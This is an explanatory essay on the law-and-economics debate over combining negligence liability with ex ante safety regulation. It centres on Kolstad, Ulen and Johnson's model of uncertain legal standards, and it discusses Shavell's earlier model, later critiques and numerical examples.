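# Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson on combining liability with safety regulation

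## What problem did the paper address, and what had Shavell already shown?

Governments have two main ways to make firms careful about harming other people. They can set safety rules in advance, such as what equipment a factory must install before it opens, which economists call ex ante regulation. Or they can let firms choose their own precautions and let injured people sue afterwards, which is ex post liability. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, published in the American Economic Review, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) worked out when it makes sense to use both at once, and how strict the rules should then be. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) was an earlier version with the same title, circulated as a University of Illinois working paper.

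An example shows why liability or regulation is needed. Suppose a homeowner wants to cut down a tree that could fall on the neighbour's garage and do $10,000 of damage. With no precautions the chance of that is 10%, so the expected loss is $1,000. Ropes cost $300 and cut the chance to 2%, which leaves an expected loss of $200. A crane costs $700 and cuts it to 1%, or $100. Adding the cost of precautions to the expected loss gives $1,000 for doing nothing, $500 for the ropes and $800 for the crane. Ropes are therefore the best choice for the two households taken together. Economists call this the socially optimal level of precaution and write it x*. But a homeowner who never has to pay for the damage saves $300 by taking no precautions. A firm whose factory endangers the people around it has the same incentive.

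Liability changes the homeowner's costs. Under strict liability the injurer pays for the harm however careful they were, so the homeowner faces the full cost of $1,000, $500 or $800 and picks the ropes, at $500. Under negligence the injurer pays only if their care fell below the legal standard, which a court determines after the accident. If the court requires ropes, the homeowner again picks them, spending $300 and owing nothing more, and the neighbour bears the remaining $200 of expected loss. Negligence is the more common rule. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, according to *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell.

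Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, proved the general result for both rules. For negligence, it requires that the court's standard equals x* and that the injurer knows it. Taking more care than x* adds cost without reducing liability, since an injurer who takes x* already owes nothing. An injurer who takes less care pays for both that care and the expected damages. The sum of the two is lowest at x*, and even there it exceeds the cost of care alone, which is all the injurer pays by meeting the standard. The injurer therefore takes exactly x*.

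Kolstad and colleagues report that economists had mostly treated regulation and liability as substitutes, reasoning that a second remedy is wasteful if one can do the whole job, and had advised governments to choose whichever was cheaper to run. On this view, governments would leave tree-felling to lawsuits, because a permit system for every back garden would cost far more than the occasional damaged garage. They would regulate air pollution, because otherwise everyone who breathes the air would have to take the polluters to court.

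Actual policy looks quite different. Zoning rules keep a noisy, dusty cement plant away from a hospital, and the law of nuisance lets the plant's neighbours sue it as well. A drug company must test a new medicine before the US Food and Drug Administration will license it, and patients whom the medicine harms can still sue the company. In the United States one federal statute, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, regulates where and how firms handle hazardous waste, while another, the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, makes them liable for the damage. Kolstad and colleagues thought the shortage of good theoretical arguments for such joint use was "glaring". (Their drug example involves strict liability, whereas their own model is about negligence, so the fit between the puzzle and the answer is a little loose.)

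To explain joint use, someone had to find a fault in liability that regulation could repair. By the mid-1980s the literature offered two candidates.

### Not knowing what a court will require

Brown's result holds only if the injurer knows the legal standard. Real standards are often vague, and a homeowner cannot work out from "reasonable care" how many ropes to buy. Craswell and Calfee argued in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that this vagueness gives injurers incentives both to take more care and to take less.

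Uncertainty about how a court will rule can lead people to take too little care. If the homeowner thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that a court would call working without ropes negligent, going without them costs $250 in expected damages. The ropes cost $300, so the homeowner skips them.

Uncertainty about what a court will require can also lead people to take too much care. Suppose the homeowner has bought the ropes but sees an even chance that the court will require more. Expected damages are then half of $200, or $100. A second set of ropes for $50 would lower the chance of an accident only from 2% to 1.8%, which is worth $20, so society would be better off without it. But if the second set also lowers the chance of losing in court from 50% to 10%, expected damages drop to $18. The homeowner buys it because spending $50 saves $82 in expected damages.

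Whether injurers take too much or too little care depends on how widely the possible verdicts vary. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, summarises the argument that they usually take too much unless the variation is very large. Errors in the two directions need not cancel out. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, give a plausible case in which courts are as likely to require too little care as too much, and injurers still tend to take too much.

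The incentive to take too much care depends on the assumption that a negligent injurer pays for all the harm, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. Calfee and Craswell show that if the injurer owes only the extra harm caused by the lack of proper care, this incentive disappears and only the incentive to take too little care remains. Schwartz illustrates the distinction with a case from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, about a cricket ground whose fence is lower than the law requires. It would be odd to make the owner pay for a ball that would have cleared the required fence too. With a speeding car, nobody can tell which accidents the lower speed would have prevented, and Schwartz thinks courts often ignore the question and award damages for all the harm.

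Calfee and Craswell looked for a solution within liability law, by raising or lowering damages or by changing the legal standard. Kolstad and colleagues saw that adding safety regulation to liability was another possible solution.

### Shavell's case for using both

Shavell had meanwhile argued on different grounds for using liability and regulation together, in two papers that circulated in 1983 and appeared in journals in 1984. The first, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), names four factors that determine which remedy suits an activity: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each remedy costs to administer. He applied these factors in the closing pages of the second, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983).

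No agency can say how likely a particular tree is to hit a particular garage, but an agency with epidemiologists may well understand a carcinogen better than the firm that emits it. Ability to pay matters because a hotel fire or a dam collapse can do more damage than the owner can pay for. Such an owner, whom lawyers call judgment-proof, has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond its own assets. Injurers may also escape suit, because a patient may never learn whether a lung cancer came from the workplace, X-rays or neither, and because some harms are spread so thinly over so many people that no single victim gains by suing. Liability costs less to administer, since courts have work to do only after an accident while inspectors must be paid all the time. Shavell concluded that everyday accidents belong mainly to liability and that many health and environmental hazards need regulation,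 which is roughly how societies already divide them. He put only limited weight on this match and allowed that interest groups also shape the choice.

The second paper turns the first three considerations into a formal model. Firms differ in one respect, the harm h that an accident would cause. Each firm knows its own h, while the regulator knows only how h varies across firms. A firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), so its socially ideal spending is the x that minimises

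x + p(x) · h

and this ideal rises with h. Since the regulator cannot tell the firms apart, it has to set one standard for all of them, and the best single standard is the level that would suit a firm of average harm. Less dangerous firms then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

Liability gets the variation right but the level wrong. Let k be the chance that victims sue and y the firm's assets. The firm can never pay more than it owns, so it chooses the x that minimises

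x + p(x) · k · min(h, y)

Its spending still rises with h, up to the point where h equals its assets, but it falls short of the ideal whenever k is below 1 or h is above y. (Liability in this formula is strict, since the firm's payment does not depend on whether it was careful.)

In the model, when both remedies are in place, each firm spends on safety the larger of what the standard requires and what the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile. Firms that threaten small harms have the least to fear from a lawsuit, so the standard determines what they spend. The threat of a lawsuit leads firms that threaten large harms to spend more than the standard requires.

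Shavell's numerical example gives a sense of the sizes. Harm is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000, and the probability of an accident falls exponentially with spending on care. The ideal spending runs from about $69 for the least dangerous firm to about $92 for the most dangerous. Used alone, the best uniform standard is $86.12. When liability operates as well, the best standard depends on how strong liability is:

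| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | those threatening less than about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | those threatening less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | all |

In the first two cases, liability alone would work better than regulation alone, and combining them works better than either. In the third, liability is so weak that it would not lead any firm to spend more than the standard requires, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

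Shavell had already shown that a safety standard should often be lower when combined with liability than when used alone. Lowering the standard reduces care at every firm if regulation is the only remedy, but if firms also face liability, those that threaten large harms take as much care as before and only the low-harm firms take less. The regulator can then set the standard according to the average harm of the low-harm group, which is smaller than the average for all firms. As long as liability is imperfect, the joint standard stays above the ideal level of care for the least dangerous firm, and it equals the stand-alone standard when liability is too weak to affect care. If every victim sues and every firm can pay, the best standard is zero, because liability already produces ideal care.

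In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms do not. In the example with assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, firms expect a hidden component of harm worth $10,000. If that component is actually $20,000, the best joint standard rises from $70 to $81. If there is no hidden harm, the best standard is again zero, because firms that overestimate the danger are already careful enough.

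### What Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson changed

In their 1987 working paper, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson call it "startling" that the safety standard should be lower when regulation is combined with liability than when regulation is used alone. Their summary of Shavell covers the split between low-harm and high-harm firms but omits his earlier finding that the joint standard should be lower. The direction of their result was therefore less new than they suggest, though their explanation for it was new.

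Kolstad and colleagues objected that Shavell's argument depends on firms that escape lawsuits or cannot pay. Without those two problems, liability works perfectly, as Shavell's own results confirm, so regulation has nothing to correct. They chose to study this case, using a model in which the firm can pay for any harm it does and cannot count on victims not suing. The only remaining problem is the one Craswell and Calfee had studied, that the firm must choose its level of care before it knows what level a court will require. Craswell and Calfee had relied largely on verbal argument and numerical examples, with a proof for a special case. Kolstad and colleagues set out to prove Craswell and Calfee's conjectures more generally before adding a safety standard.

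They found that the standard helps where uncertainty would lead the firm to take too little care and does harm where uncertainty would lead it to take too much. They also found that the best standard is generally below x*. Shavell's standard forces low-harm firms to spend more than the threat of a lawsuit would make them spend. In the later model, the standard changes what the firm expects a court to require, so the firm may spend well above the standard.

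## How does a safety standard correct a negligence rule whose demands are uncertain?

The 1987 working paper by Kolstad and colleagues sets out the model for a single firm, whose level of care is x. Care costs the firm C(x). The expected accident loss, A(x), falls as care rises, but each further unit of care lowers it by less. At the social optimum x*, where C(x) + A(x) is lowest, one more unit of care costs exactly what it saves in accidents:

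C′(x*) = −A′(x*)

(The prime marks the change that one more unit of care brings. A′ is negative because losses fall.)

The court in this model is competent. After an accident it hears evidence about how dangerous the activity was, and it requires the care that would have been best in the light of that evidence. The firm had to choose without the evidence, so it can only guess. A probability density q(x) describes its guesses: q is high at levels of care that the firm thinks a court may well require, and low at levels it thinks unlikely. R(x) is the chance that the court's standard turns out to be higher than x. A firm that takes care x therefore expects to lose in court with probability R(x), and if it loses it owes the whole loss. Its expected costs are

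C(x) + A(x)R(x)

The five propositions in the 1990 article by Kolstad and colleagues also depend on this formula, which assumes that accidents do the same harm on average whether the court turns out to be strict or lenient.

Some invented numbers make the model easier to follow. Measure care by what the firm spends on it, in thousands of dollars, so that C(x) = x. With no care the expected loss is $100,000, and each further $1,000 of care lowers it by about 5%:

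A(x) = 100e^(−x/20)

Spending on care is worthwhile until the remaining loss falls to $20,000, where the 5% saved by the next unit equals its $1,000 cost. The loss reaches that level at x* = 32.2, or $32,200 of care. Suppose the firm's guesses about the legal standard follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 32.2, so that the firm is right on average. The standard deviation measures how unsure the firm is.

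### Two gains from extra care

A firm that takes a little more care gains in two ways. First, accidents do less damage, so the firm has less to pay if it loses in court. Kolstad and colleagues call this the injury effect, and it equals −A′(x)R(x). Second, the firm is less likely to lose in court, which they call the liability effect. This equals A(x)q(x), the whole expected loss multiplied by the drop in the chance of having to pay it. The firm adds care until the two gains together no longer cover the cost of another unit of care.

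To find out whether the firm stops too early or too late, look at its position at x*. The change in its costs from one more unit of care is C′(x*) + A′(x*)R(x*) − A(x*)q(x*). Since A′(x*) equals −C′(x*), this becomes

C′(x*)[1 − R(x*)] − A(x*)q(x*)

If the result is positive, more care would raise the firm's costs at x*, so the firm takes less care than x*. If the result is negative, it takes more. The working paper assumes that the firm's cost curve has a single lowest point, so the slope at x* shows which side of x* that point is on. Calfee and Craswell had reached the same test in different notation.

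The first term is the part of the benefit of care that the firm ignores, which is why the homeowner might skip the ropes. The second term is a benefit that only the firm enjoys, because the victim bears any loss for which the firm escapes liability in court. This benefit is why the homeowner might buy a second set of ropes.

### When is there too little care?

In the example, the firm at x* has a 50% chance of losing in court. The injury effect is then worth 50 cents for each extra dollar of care, however unsure the firm is. The liability effect depends heavily on how unsure it is:

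| Standard deviation ($1,000s) | Injury effect at x*, per extra dollar of care | Liability effect at x*, per extra dollar of care | Care the firm chooses ($1,000s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $7.98 | 34.2 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $1.60 | 36.7 |
| 10 | $0.50 | $0.80 | 35.0 |
| 16 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 32.2 |
| 30 | $0.50 | $0.27 | 28.1 |

With a standard deviation of 10, an extra dollar of care at x* saves the firm $1.30, so the firm takes more care than x*. With a standard deviation of 30, the extra dollar saves only 77 cents, so the firm takes less care than x*. The switch occurs at a standard deviation of about 16.

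Proposition 1 shows more generally that a firm takes too little care when uncertainty is large enough and too much when it is small enough. A little extra care carries the firm past most of the possible standards if they lie close together, but hardly improves its chances if they are far apart. The size of the error does not grow steadily with uncertainty, though. When the standard deviation is 1, the firm needs only about $2,000 of extra care to be nearly safe from liability, and as the uncertainty shrinks to nothing the firm returns to x*, consistent with Brown's result. Strict liability avoids the problem because it sets no standard of care for the firm to guess, as Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) point out in a survey of liability rules.

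Kolstad and colleagues use genetic engineering as their example of great uncertainty. In 1987 scientists knew little about what accidents it might cause or how bad they would be. A court hearing one of the first cases would have found it hard to decide how much testing or what warnings had been appropriate, and a firm would have found it harder still to predict the court's decision. Car accidents are their example of little uncertainty, because the costs and benefits of precautions are familiar and courts have decided many similar cases. The model therefore predicts that the genetic engineering firm will take too little care and that the driver will, if anything, take too much.

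Under Proposition 2, the firm takes too little care if the last unit needed to reach the optimal level, x*, is expensive enough, and too much if that unit is cheap enough. If the last unit is expensive, it must also be effective, because otherwise society would not want the firm to buy it. A firm that expects to escape liability half the time ignores half of that benefit, so it ignores more when the care is more effective.

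In the example, suppose that each unit of care costs twice as much and that losses fall twice as fast, with C(x) = 2x and A(x) = 500e^(−x/10). The optimum is still 32.2 and the remaining loss is still $20,000. But the turning point drops from 16 to 8, and the firm with a standard deviation of 10, which used to take too much care, now takes slightly too little (31.4). The turning point depends on the cost of the last unit of care relative to the loss that remains. This fits Calfee and Craswell's remark that too little care is most likely where the right precautions would remove almost all the risk. A firm then gains little from escaping liability for the small loss that remains.

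Proposition 3 drops the assumption that the firm is right on average. A firm takes too little care if it expects courts to be lenient enough, and too much if it expects them to be severe enough. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, the firm takes less than the socially optimal care, x*, if it expects an average standard below about 27. If it expects 20, it chooses a care level of 27.8, which is more than it thinks a court is likely to require but still less than x*.

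Kolstad and colleagues admit that it is hard to say why the firm alone should be biased. They suggest that firms may expect juries to misjudge the costs of accidents or of precautions in a consistent direction. They seem to have swapped their two examples, since they link a lung disease that appears two decades after the negligence, when its cause is hard to prove, to an expectation of severity, and juries' sympathy for victims to an expectation of leniency. They regard this proposition as intuitive and probably less significant than the first. Their formal version also widens the firm's uncertainty whenever it shifts the firm's expectations towards severity. Since wide uncertainty itself reduces care, the proposition is more secure if the spread of the firm's expectations stays fixed while their average moves.

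### How regulation enters

A regulator now also requires the firm to take at least a level s of care. The firm and the regulator both know s, and enforcement is certain. According to what Kolstad and colleagues describe as the conventional wisdom, this rule affects only firms that would otherwise take less care than s, so liability keeps the firm at x* unless s exceeds x*.

In their model, the safety standard also leads the firm to expect that no court will require less care than the regulator did, though a court may require more. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007) say in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* that American law fits this assumption fairly well. Most American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, while a firm that obeyed the statute can still lose. If the regulator requires a care level of 40, a firm that took 39 is negligent, and a firm that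 took 40 may be too, because the court may have required 50.

In a more recent survey of reported decisions, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard almost never settles a case in the firm's favour, which supports one half of the assumption. The other half has less support. They found that non-compliance is rarely enough to decide a case against the firm, so s may not be a strict lower limit on what courts require.

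Once the firm has ruled out every legal standard below s, the remaining possibilities must again add up to 100%. Kolstad and colleagues assume that each becomes more likely in the same proportion. The same thing happens when someone rolls a die and reports that the number is at least three: the chance of a six rises from one in six to one in four. The chance that the legal standard is at least s was R(s), so the firm divides by R(s). A firm that takes care x now expects to lose in court with probability R(x)/R(s), and its expected costs are

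C(x) + A(x)R(x)/R(s)

for any x of at least s. Because R(s) is less than 1, the division makes both the injury effect and the liability effect larger. The cost of care has not changed, so the firm takes more of it. Raising s makes R(s) smaller and strengthens both effects again. (Kolstad and colleagues warn that their results from here on depend on this way of revising beliefs, which they chose because it is the simplest.)

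It follows that a safety standard always increases care, so it improves matters when a firm was taking too little, at least until care reaches x*, and makes them worse when a firm was already taking too much (Proposition 4). The size of the increase depends on how likely the firm had thought it that the negligence standard would fall below the regulatory minimum. For the firm with a standard deviation of 10, a minimum of 10.4 excludes only about 1.5% of the possibilities and raises care from 35.0 to 35.2. A minimum of 20 raises it to 36.2, and a minimum of 32.2 raises it to 40.6. This firm was already taking too much care at 35.0, so it is best to set no safety standard for it.

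Kolstad and colleagues conclude that regulation and negligence should operate together where the legal standard is very uncertain, where firms expect it to be much too low, or where care is expensive at the optimum. Otherwise governments should use one or the other. They suggest this might explain why governments usually regulate new harms, such as escapes of toxic substances, and leave familiar ones, such as car accidents, to liability. But cars are a poor example of liability working alone, because drivers face speed limits as well as lawsuits. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci also cite an American federal statute that sets safety standards for motor vehicles and expressly provides that meeting them does not exempt anyone from liability.

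If a regulator knows enough to announce a minimum in advance, courts could presumably announce the same minimum, making a second system unnecessary. Kolstad and colleagues raise this objection and answer that the liability system as it exists cannot make such a reform, but they do not explain why. One reason is that courts rule on the cases people bring to them, so a firm may have no ruling to guide it until after the first accident.

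### Why the best standard is below the social optimum

For the firm with a standard deviation of 30, which takes only 28.1 when liability is the only remedy, the example gives these results:

| Safety standard ($1,000s) | Chance of losing in court at x* | Care the firm chooses ($1,000s) | Care plus expected losses ($1,000s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.1 | 52.63 |
| 5 | 61% | 31.2 | 52.21 |
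| 10.4 | 65% | 32.2 | 52.19 |
| 20 | 76% | 34.4 | 52.31 |
| 32.2 | 100% | 38.3 | 53.04 |

(The bell curve for this firm puts about 14% of the probability below zero, which one can read as the chance that a court would require no care at all.)

The best standard is 10.4, which leads the firm to spend 32.2, about three times the required amount. Without liability, the firm would spend only 10.4 under that standard, so the regulator would have to require 32.2 to get the same spending. But with liability, requiring 32.2 leads the firm to spend 38.3, which leaves society worse off than having no safety standard.

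The last row shows why. When the regulator requires x*, the firm concludes that a court will require at least x* and almost certainly more. A firm that takes exactly x* therefore expects to lose every lawsuit and pay for all the harm, as under strict liability. That alone would be enough to keep it at x*, but more care also improves its chances in court, so it takes more than x*. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci give a similar explanation, that courts would still sometimes punish firms that met an optimal safety standard, and the firms would take excessive care to protect themselves.

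Proposition 5 makes this precise. Repeating the test at x* with the revised beliefs, and looking for the s at which the firm has no reason to move in either direction, gives

C′(x*)[R(s) − R(x*)] = A(x*)q(x*)

The right-hand side is positive as long as the firm sees some chance of a legal standard close to x*. R(s) must then be greater than R(x*), and since R falls as care rises, s must be below x*. In the example, an extra dollar of care at x* saves the firm 77 cents under liability alone. To raise this to a dollar, the regulator must set s so that R(s) is 0.77, because the saving is divided by R(s). Setting s at 10.4 does this by excluding the lowest 23% of possible legal standards.

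The best standard equals x* only if q(x*) is zero, meaning that the firm sees no chance of a court choosing a standard at x*. Kolstad and colleagues consider that unlikely. They would also set the standard at x* if nobody could win a lawsuit against the firm, leaving regulation as its only incentive to take care.

If the firm thinks x* is the single most likely legal standard, the equation implies that s is below x* by at least A(x*)/C′(x*), which is 20 in the example. The best safety standard for this firm is therefore at most 12.2, however unsure the firm is. It is 10.4 if the standard deviation of the firm's beliefs is 30 and 6.7 if it is 20, but if it is 10, any safety standard does harm. A regulator that knows exactly how much care society needs could still set the wrong standard if it misjudges how uncertain firms are about the legal standard.

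## How much does the result depend on its assumptions?

The cost formula behind all five propositions, C(x) + A(x)R(x), does not follow from the assumptions that Kolstad and colleagues state. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) pointed out the gap in a short comment in the American Economic Review. A firm pays only when a court finds it negligent, so its costs depend on the average loss in those cases, not on the average over all cases. The formula should be

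C(x) + Ã(x)R(x)

where Ã(x) is the expected loss given that the court requires more care than x. The two averages can differ because the court in the model requires more care when the evidence shows greater danger, and greater danger usually means larger losses.

The firm in this example has an ideal care level of 32.2 (in thousands of dollars). If expected losses are equally likely to be 50% higher or 50% lower than A(x), a court would require care of 40.3 when they are higher and 18.3 when they are lower. A firm that takes 32.2 therefore loses in court only when expected losses are higher, and they are then $30,000 instead of $20,000. Its expected payment is $15,000, compared with $10,000 under the original formula. The injury effect is also larger, at 75 cents for each extra dollar of care instead of 50. In this example, the original formula overstates how much of the benefit of care the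 firm ignores, but the firm still ignores some.

Ewerhart and Schmitz repair the proofs by adding two premises that they call mild. Courts award damages for the harm an accident could have been expected to do rather than the harm it did, and the probability of an accident does not depend on anything the court learns later. The original formula then holds, but the court's behavior is a little odd. It uses what it has learned about the severity of accidents to decide how careful the firm should have been, then ignores the same information when it sets damages. The formula is easier to defend if legal standards vary because judges and juries differ, since a strict jury does not make an accident worse. Kolstad and colleagues also allow for this kind of uncertainty.

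The average legal standard need not equal x*, although Kolstad and colleagues write that it "clearly" does. In the example above, the average of 40.3 and 18.3 is 29.3 rather than x*, because ideal care rises less than in proportion to the danger. Proposition 1 assumes that the two are equal. Proposition 3 covers what happens without that assumption, and the equation for the best safety standard does not need it. Kolstad and colleagues admitted that it is difficult to explain why a firm would expect courts to be lenient on average. Dropping the assumption helps, because even a firm that understood the courts perfectly could then expect leniency.

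### What happens to the lenient courts?

A more serious question concerns the courts that would have required less than s. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the firm rules those legal standards out and raises the probability of all the higher ones in proportion. Suppose instead that a court that would have required less than s now requires exactly s, and that stricter courts carry on as before. Then, for any level of care x that is at least s:

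chance that the court requires more than x = R(x)

expected costs = C(x) + A(x)R(x)

At any level of care that meets the regulatory minimum s, a firm faces the same costs as under liability alone. A firm that already takes more care than s therefore changes nothing, while one that takes less raises its care only to s, because its costs rise steadily beyond the level it would have chosen freely. If liability alone produces too little care, the regulator should require x*, the socially optimal level. This is close to the conventional wisdom that Kolstad and colleagues set out to overturn.

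The two assumptions give very different results for the firm with a standard deviation of 30:

| Safety standard ($1,000s) | Care if lenient courts spread out above s | Care if lenient courts settle at s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 10.4 | 32.2 | 28.1 |
| 20 | 34.4 | 28.1 |
| 32.2 | 38.3 | 32.2 |

The proportional rule is right for the die but seems less realistic for a court. The die has already been rolled, and the report only gives information about the result, whereas a safety standard can change what a court does. A judge who thought 15 was enough, and who must now insist on 20, has no obvious reason to insist on 50. The doctrine that breaching a safety statute is negligence in itself seems to work this way, since the court adopts the statute's requirement as its own minimum.

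The argument for the other assumption is that firms may learn something from a regulation about danger or about how courts will think. According to De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, Burrows's *Combining regulation and legal liability for the control of external costs* (1999) studied cases in which the safety standard signals how courts will apply the negligence rule. A firm that learns of a strict safety standard might then reasonably expect stricter courts too.

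In a mixed case, for example, half of the probability the firm had placed below s might move to s itself and half spread over the higher standards in proportion. The best safety standard for the firm in the table is then 23.0, still below x* but more than twice the original 10.4. If less than about 31% spreads upwards, the best safety standard is x*. Proposition 5 therefore holds only if a fair number of lenient courts become stricter than the regulator, and whether they would is an empirical question.

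### Other liability rules

Proposition 5 also needs a negligent firm to pay for all the harm. If, as in Calfee and Craswell's alternative, it owes only the extra harm caused by its lack of care, the liability effect disappears. The condition for the best safety standard becomes

C′(x*)[R(s) − R(x*)] = 0

and s must equal x*, even if lenient courts spread out in the way Kolstad and colleagues assume. The firm with a standard deviation of 30 would take only 22.7 without regulation, so it needs a safety standard more than before. But that standard should be 32.2, not 10.4.

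The result also changes under a compliance defence, where obeying the regulation shields the firm from liability. A firm that takes exactly s then owes nothing and has no financial reason to take more care, so the regulator again has to require x*. Kolstad and colleagues set this case aside, saying that no court at the time treated compliance as a complete defence. But De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci note that compliance can still help persuade a jury that the firm behaved reasonably. To the extent that it does, a safety standard lowers the firm's chance of losing in court, which works against the effect in the model.

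Makers of some regulated products now have something close to a full defence against liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, cite two US Supreme Court decisions. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the court held that Food and Drug Administration approval of medical devices pre-empts, or displaces, liability lawsuits under state law. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), it declined to extend this to drugs. Geistfeld, writing in the Iowa Law Review, argues that pre-emption, the compliance defence and the rule that breaching a regulation is negligence in itself all depend on whether the regulation rests on a policy decision relevant to the victim's claim. On that view, a court may have little to add if the regulator has already weighed the costs and benefits of further care, but has much more to decide if the regulator has only set a bare minimum.

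Under strict liability, a firm doesn't have to guess a legal standard, so it chooses x* if it can pay damages and its victims always sue. A safety standard below x* then has no effect, and one above x* forces the firm to take too much care.

### If regulation can reach the optimum, why have liability?

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, raises a more fundamental objection than the error in the cost formula. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, the regulator knows x* and enforces its rules perfectly, so it could get exactly x* by requiring it and abolishing liability. Adding liability and lowering the safety standard produces the same care less directly. The model therefore doesn't explain why a government that already regulates would want a negligence rule, though it can explain why a government with a negligence rule might want regulation.

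This seems right, and it weakens the claim to have explained why liability and regulation are used together. It does not affect the advice to a regulator that has to work alongside negligence suits. That regulator must decide how strict to be, and Proposition 5 gives the answer if the assumption about lenient courts holds.

The cost of enforcement could supply the missing reason for liability. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) argues that a negligence rule is cheaper to enforce because the injurer's care is checked only when harm occurs, while a regulator ordinarily checks it regardless. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledged that their model omits administrative costs, victims' own precautions, bankruptcy and errors by regulators. They thought that regulatory errors would change the best safety standard for firms that take too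 little care, but not their advice against regulating firms that already take too much.

Shavell's earlier model gives a reason to keep both remedies, because both regulation and liability are flawed in it. The problems in that model can occur alongside an uncertain legal standard, and the running example can show what happens if they do.

If victims sue only some of the time, the injury effect and the liability effect shrink in the same proportion. For the firm with a standard deviation of 30, the best safety standard rises from 10.4 to 17.4 if 10% of victims do not sue, to 23.6 if 20% do not, and to 32.2 once about 35% do not. Liability then adds nothing to regulation, as in the last row of Shavell's example.

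When unpredictable courts would lead a firm to take too much care, victims' failure to sue can offset the excess. The firm with a standard deviation of 10 chooses a care level of 35.0 if every victim sues. If about 23% do not, it chooses the efficient level, 32.2, without any safety standard. Making it easier for victims to sue this firm would then make matters worse, unless courts also became more predictable.

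De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci show that a low safety standard can work even if the firm knows exactly what a court will require. Suppose the court is certain to require the firm to spend 32.2 on safety, but victims sue only 30% of the time. The firm can spend 32.2 and owe nothing, or spend 8.1 and expect total costs of 28.1, including damages, so it spends 8.1. If a regulator requires at least 23, the firm can no longer legally do that. Spending only 23 would bring its expected total cost to slightly more than 32.2, so it spends 32.2 instead. Any safety standard from about 22.5 to 32.2 has the same effect.

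In De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's account, the regulator needs much less information than in the model of Kolstad and colleagues, because it can make fairly large errors without doing harm. They add that it need not enforce its rule fully, since the threat of lawsuits already gives firms part of the incentive to obey. But their explanation assumes that some firms escape lawsuits or cannot pay damages, an assumption Kolstad and colleagues were trying to avoid.

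### Later reasons for using both

Schmitz thought Shavell's explanation also relied on courts making the same mistake forever, and he wanted one that did not. If only 90% of victims sue, courts could divide each award by 0.9, so that firms pay the right amount on average. Schmitz proves that if courts do this and all firms have the same assets, using liability and regulation together is never better than using the better of the two alone. Liability already produces ideal care from every firm whose assets cover its expected liability. To get more care from the other firms, the regulator would have to require more than liability can induce from any firm, and then liability has no effect. Limited assets are therefore not enough to justify joint use in his model.

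Differences in assets are enough. Suppose an accident would do any amount of harm up to $1 million, with every amount equally likely. Measure care by the chance x that it prevents the accident, and let it cost x²/2 in millions of dollars. Ideal care then equals the harm in millions, so a firm that threatens $300,000 of harm should take 0.3. Half the firms can pay for anything and half own nothing. Compared with ideal care, these invented numbers give the following average losses:

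| Policy | Safety standard | Average loss per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | none | $83,300 |
| Regulation alone | 0.50 | $41,700 |
| Both | 0.41 | $28,600 |

Regulation controls the poor firms, and liability makes the rich firms that threaten large harms do more than the safety standard requires. The standard is lower under joint use because it now forces unnecessary care only on rich firms that threaten little harm, and lowering it spares them some of the cost. Schmitz therefore ranks the safety standards in the same order as Shavell and Kolstad and colleagues, without assuming that the law is uncertain. He concedes that joint use loses its advantage if the regulator can set different standards for rich and poor firms, though such a rule might violate constitutional equal protection.

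Schwartzstein and Shleifer also assume that courts make errors, but they study a different consequence. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, the firm always operates and only its care varies. Schwartzstein and Shleifer let firms stay out of business, and assume that a business is often worth more to society than to its owner. A new drug, for example, may benefit patients by far more than the company earns from it. In their model, some firms are unsafe and should take a precaution, others are safe and need not, and courts sometimes confuse the two.

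Suppose the precaution costs $1 million. Without it, an unsafe firm has a 10% chance of an accident and a safe firm has a 5% chance. Courts misjudge a firm's type 20% of the time, so an unsafe firm without the precaution has only an 8% chance of paying damages. Damages must therefore be at least $12.5 million to make unsafe firms take the precaution. A safe firm without it then has a 1% chance of paying those damages by mistake, an average cost of $125,000. If the firm expects to earn less than that, it stays out of business, no matter how valuable its product is to others.

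A regulator can help by certifying safe firms in advance and limiting their liability. If regulators also make mistakes, Schwartzstein and Shleifer would still exempt certified firms from liability completely when even an unsafe firm that takes no precautions does more good than harm. Otherwise, they would let victims sue certified firms for reduced damages. Regulation lowers a firm's risk of liability in their model but raises it in the model of Kolstad and colleagues.

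That difference matters even for the firm in the running example. The best safety standard of 10.4 reduces the combined cost of care and accidents by about $440 but raises the firm's own expected costs by about $3,500, because the firm spends more on care and is more likely to lose in court. If the extra cost drives useful firms out of business, the loss could easily exceed the gain. When the private and social value of a business are the same, Schwartzstein and Shleifer find no role for regulation, since strict liability leads firms to choose the right levels of care and activity.

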